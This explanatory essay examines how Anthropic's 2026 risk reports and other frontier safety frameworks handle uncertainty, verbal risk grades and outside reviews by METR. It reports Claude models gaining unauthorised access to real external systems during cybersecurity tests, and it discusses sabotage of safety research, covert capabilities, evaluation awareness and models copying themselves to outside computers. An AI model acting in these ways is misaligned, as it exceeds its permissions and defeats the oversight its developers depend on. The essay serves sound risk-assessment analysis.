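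People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a precautionary classification as no evidence at all. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a capability threshold to persuade governments and other developers to act. By 2026 it had found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". A combined rating was enough for Anthropic to decide on its safeguards, but not to persuade people who wanted to know what the company had found.

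A company could easily fix the labels by adding "demonstrated" or "not ruled out" to the name of the class. Both versions would trigger the same safeguards, and anyone who repeated the label would also be saying whether the danger had been demonstrated or just not ruled out.

### Who decides when doubt counts

How strictly a rule for acting under doubt is applied depends on who decides whether there is doubt. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They still make the final decision on most of the company's risk reports, but the board and an independent trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models.

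Anthropic has not always treated doubt the same way. Its 2025 policy also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Such difficulty had led it to apply the next class of safeguards to Opus 4, but this time it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The threshold would have required something similar, so the practical difference may have been small. But an outsider could not have predicted from the policy that only the doubt about Opus 4 would change a model's classification.

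*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar discretion across the industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

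Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether a danger counts as ruled out at a 10% chance or only at one in a million. Scores for oversight were also low. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

These scores measure what companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to develop the standard they used, and they accept that scoring involves judgement. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Low scores may also be natural in such a young field.

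Outsiders also have trouble checking the safeguards. OpenAI's High class requires both security controls and protection against misuse. According to the AI Lab Watch post on *ChatGPT Agent*, the security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Regulators have started to give these frameworks legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, the California law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law can hold a company to a rule like "apply the stronger safeguards unless the upper bound is below 35%". If the framework says only that the company will act when it considers a danger plausible, a regulator would struggle to show that the company broke it by deciding the evidence was good enough.

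## How did Anthropic's August 2026 risk ratings treat growing uncertainty?

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published regular reports that grade the risk of a catastrophe from its models in words such as "very low" and "low". The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally.

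By August 2026, Anthropic had become less sure about two risks, and it treated them differently. It gave a worse rating for misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions. For automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of AI and other technologies, it said it was less confident than before.

### A worse grade and a confidence statement

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". This rating covers the risk that models will use their access to an organisation's systems to tamper with its work, for example by altering the results of safety research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" because of "increased uncertainty". According to a news report on the trading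 platform Webull, part of this uncertainty came from disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July and in August found the fourth, which dated from January. These discoveries gave the company new information about its models without changing the models themselves.

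For automated research, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to accelerate it. The company treats a doubling as an early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. In August it concluded that its models had not reached this threshold and rated the overall risk as low. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company was "less confident" in its conclusion about the threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was because the models scored so well on the company's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer register improvement.

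Models could still score higher on a newer test, in which they had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview, an April model, could diagnose reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

The statement about automated research shows readers which evidence has weakened and that harder tests would help. For the misalignment rating, readers can find this kind of information in the explanation behind the rating, but not in the word "low" itself.

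### What the February ratings were

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a summary table with a rating for each danger. This is how three of them changed:

| Danger | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low |

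*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports the rating for automated research (the second row) as unchanged at "low", but the February table gives "very low". The confusion may come from a sentence below the table in which Anthropic calls the risks "low" for all four of its priority dangers.

The rating for automated research therefore also became one step worse, which makes the contrast between the two practices less clear. Anthropic reported its loss of confidence separately, but that loss may have contributed to the worse rating. The models' greater ability may also have contributed, since Mythos Preview was a large advance on the model that the February report covered.

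The third row is a correction. For eleven months, until April 2026, safeguards against requests about biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at about 133 million. Anthropic had not noticed the lapse when it rated the risk in February, so at least one of its four ratings rested on a false assumption. This somewhat supports allowing for undiscovered mistakes.

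The fourth danger was new types of chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic rated in February as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This grade is worse than the other three. Although it states the risk and the uncertainty separately, a reader cannot tell whether it is worse because the danger is greater or because Anthropic knows less about it.

### How Anthropic built the misalignment rating

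In August Anthropic divided the risk into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it affects behaviour across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product of three factors, and the total is the sum of the three products:

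Risk from one kind = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but they are useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. Anthropic estimated them in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
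| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

In the main claims of its argument, Anthropic did not estimate how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. It was also less confident in its "low" rating for context-dependent misalignment than in its "very unlikely" rating for pervasive misalignment, so it reported confidence within the risk calculation as well as alongside the result.

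### What it means to multiply "low" by "likely"

When words only rank risks from lower to higher, we can infer little from them beyond that preventing some of the harm doesn't raise the risk and that the total risk is at least as high as each of its parts. Any further calculation requires numbers. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Let each figure be a chance of catastrophe:

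| Kind of misalignment | Before prevention | Share not prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% |
| Total | | | 0.19% |

If "very low" means below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%, all three results are "very low" but their total is "low". If "very low" instead means below 0.3% and "low" means 0.3% to 3%, the total is also "very low". The 0.5% in the first and last rows is "low" on both scales, so two assessors who agree on every word in Anthropic's table could still disagree about the total.

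The example's total also depends on an ungraded factor, the assumed 10% chance that unknown pervasive misalignment would lead to catastrophe if nobody prevented it. If that chance were 100%, the second row would be 0.4% and the total 0.55%, which is low on either scale.

Multiplication also requires each factor to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Mowshowitz objects on this ground to the grade of "somewhat likely" for preventing harm from pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists and the company has failed to detect it, the company is less likely to prevent the harm. Raising the share not prevented from 40% to 90% would increase the second row from 0.04% to 0.09%. The effect on the total is modest because the chance of such misalignment is only 1% in the example.

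### A "low" part in a "very low" total

Anthropic set aside misalignment deliberately built into a model because it considered the risk low. Mowshowitz replies that this alone rules out an overall rating of "very low", since the overall risk must be at least as high as the risk from any one part. On this reading, Anthropic's arguments never supported "very low", so rating the risk "low" was not an extra precaution.

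The objection is correct if "low" is a separate grade above "very low". But people also use "low" to mean "low or lower", as Anthropic did in February when it called all four risks low after rating three of them very low. The IPCC's terms for likelihood overlap in the same way. If the August claim about engineered misalignment means "no worse than low", it sets no minimum for the total. Anthropic may also have meant "very low" to describe only the three kinds it analysed. Stating a range for each grade and exactly what each rating covers would settle both questions.

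### A correction or a penalty

Suppose that the arguments really did support "very low". Whether greater uncertainty then justifies "low" depends on what the lower grade already included.

Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving noticeable signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The factors in the calculation would then get worse together.

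The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments applies here. In the example, the total risk is 0.19% if the claim about covert capabilities is true. Suppose it would be 5% if the claim were false. Before the incidents, the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the claim is false. Afterwards, it thinks the chance is 5%:

Before: 0.99 × 0.19% + 0.01 × 5% = about 0.24%

After: 0.95 × 0.19% + 0.05 × 5% = about 0.43%

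If the boundary between "very low" and "low" is 0.3%, the rating moves to "low", even though the risk is still 0.19% if the arguments are sound. If Anthropic reasoned similarly, the new rating is a correction needed to reflect expected harm. But if its "very low" rating already included the chance that its arguments were wrong, moving to "low" was a penalty for ambiguity. The quoted explanation fits either reading, although "an abundance of caution" sounds more like a penalty.

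Anthropic lists limitations of its assessment, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often (evaluation awareness) than it believes. A regulator who treats a "low" risk as medium because of these limitations may be counting the same doubts twice if the rating already accounts for them.

Anthropic did at least publish both the grade it thought its arguments supported and the grade it chose. Readers of the full text can therefore see the margin between the two, as they can with the European banks' margin. But Anthropic's margin is one step on a scale with no numbers, so nobody can say how much of it should be removed if further study resolves the doubts about the incidents.

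Some of that study followed within weeks. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. It still planned to assess another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. The search resolves part of the uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the models have abilities that don't appear in transcripts.

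Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone would justify a rating of "low", even for someone convinced by the arguments. He isn't convinced, and is inclined to rate the risk as medium. He had expected better arguments, so reading the case for safety made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. This is reasonable if he assumes that Anthropic presented its strongest case.

He also doubts that Anthropic can rule out misalignment in general by addressing eight ways it could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. The company chose the eight and then prepared for them, so they are not a fair sample of what might go wrong.

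### "Very low, but higher than for previous models"

Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Mythos Preview in April and had kept the grade. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The calculation was simpler than the one in August. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the company assessed attempt and success separately and then combined the two assessments.

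Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, and the company had improved its monitoring. But the model was also much more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision. The jump in ability also weakened some of the evidence. Anthropic relied partly on its experience that earlier models had not pursued dangerous goals, but gave this less weight because Mythos Preview differed more from those models than they had from one another. Anthropic's judgment that the risk was "higher than for previous models" therefore reflects both the model's greater ability and the company's greater ignorance about it.

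This wording has an advantage over the August rating because it separates the grade from the direction of change. A reader learns that the risk has risen but is still within the lowest grade.

The April wording could also hide a gradual increase in risk. Five models in a row could each be rated "very low, but higher than for previous models". If each were 50% riskier than the one before, the fifth would be about 7.6 times as risky as the model before the first. Without a numerical boundary between grades, the company doesn't have to change the grade at any particular point.

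The ratings are harder to compare because the categories also changed. Anthropic's February assessment included harm from models' more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August assessments excluded honest mistakes. This change cannot explain why the August rating is worse than February's, because it removed a source of harm.

### How news reports explained the change

The Next Web reported that most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, and wrote that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents without mentioning that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported the old rating. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) also attributed the change to the incidents.

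A reader of these articles would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous. The articles correctly attributed the rating change to the incidents but didn't explain why the incidents changed the rating. Webull reported that greater uncertainty was part of the reason.

Anthropic stated its confidence separately for automated research, and its doubt reached readers more easily there. SiliconANGLE quoted "less confident" from that assessment, but left uncertainty out of its explanation of the misalignment rating in the same article. This is only a handful of articles, but it is what one would expect if journalists repeat a rating and whatever is attached to it, and leave out reasoning that appears further down.

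The coverage also introduced errors that no choice of rating would have prevented. SiliconANGLE described the misalignment category as covering "smaller hazards", although it concerns actions that could lead to catastrophe. It also misdated Anthropic's 30 July disclosure to June, and SC Media copied both mistakes.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with its evidence

METR, which evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings. In these reviews, METR assesses a rating separately from the support for it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

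Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small and that its questions were too coarse and framed in a way that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. So the rating may have been correct in February without being justified by what Anthropic had published. A company needs to know this to learn from its assessments, because a correct answer from a weak survey is no reason to trust the next one.

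METR (2026) had reached a similar judgement about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record reduces ignorance only about harms that would appear quickly and that people would notice.

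Reviewers' limited access also makes their agreement weaker evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could check whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, but not whether the company's records supported that reasoning. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

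METR had much more access when it assessed automated research. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because crossing the threshold is only an early warning.

METR therefore accepted the grade and questioned the claim that Anthropic had admitted being less confident in. The separate statement was useful because it had pointed readers to the weaker part of the assessment almost three months earlier, which a worse grade would not have done. But the statement included no probability that the models had crossed the threshold, so "less confident than before" could describe a fall from 99% to 95% or from 80% to 55%.

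Outsiders have little chance of working out that figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant.
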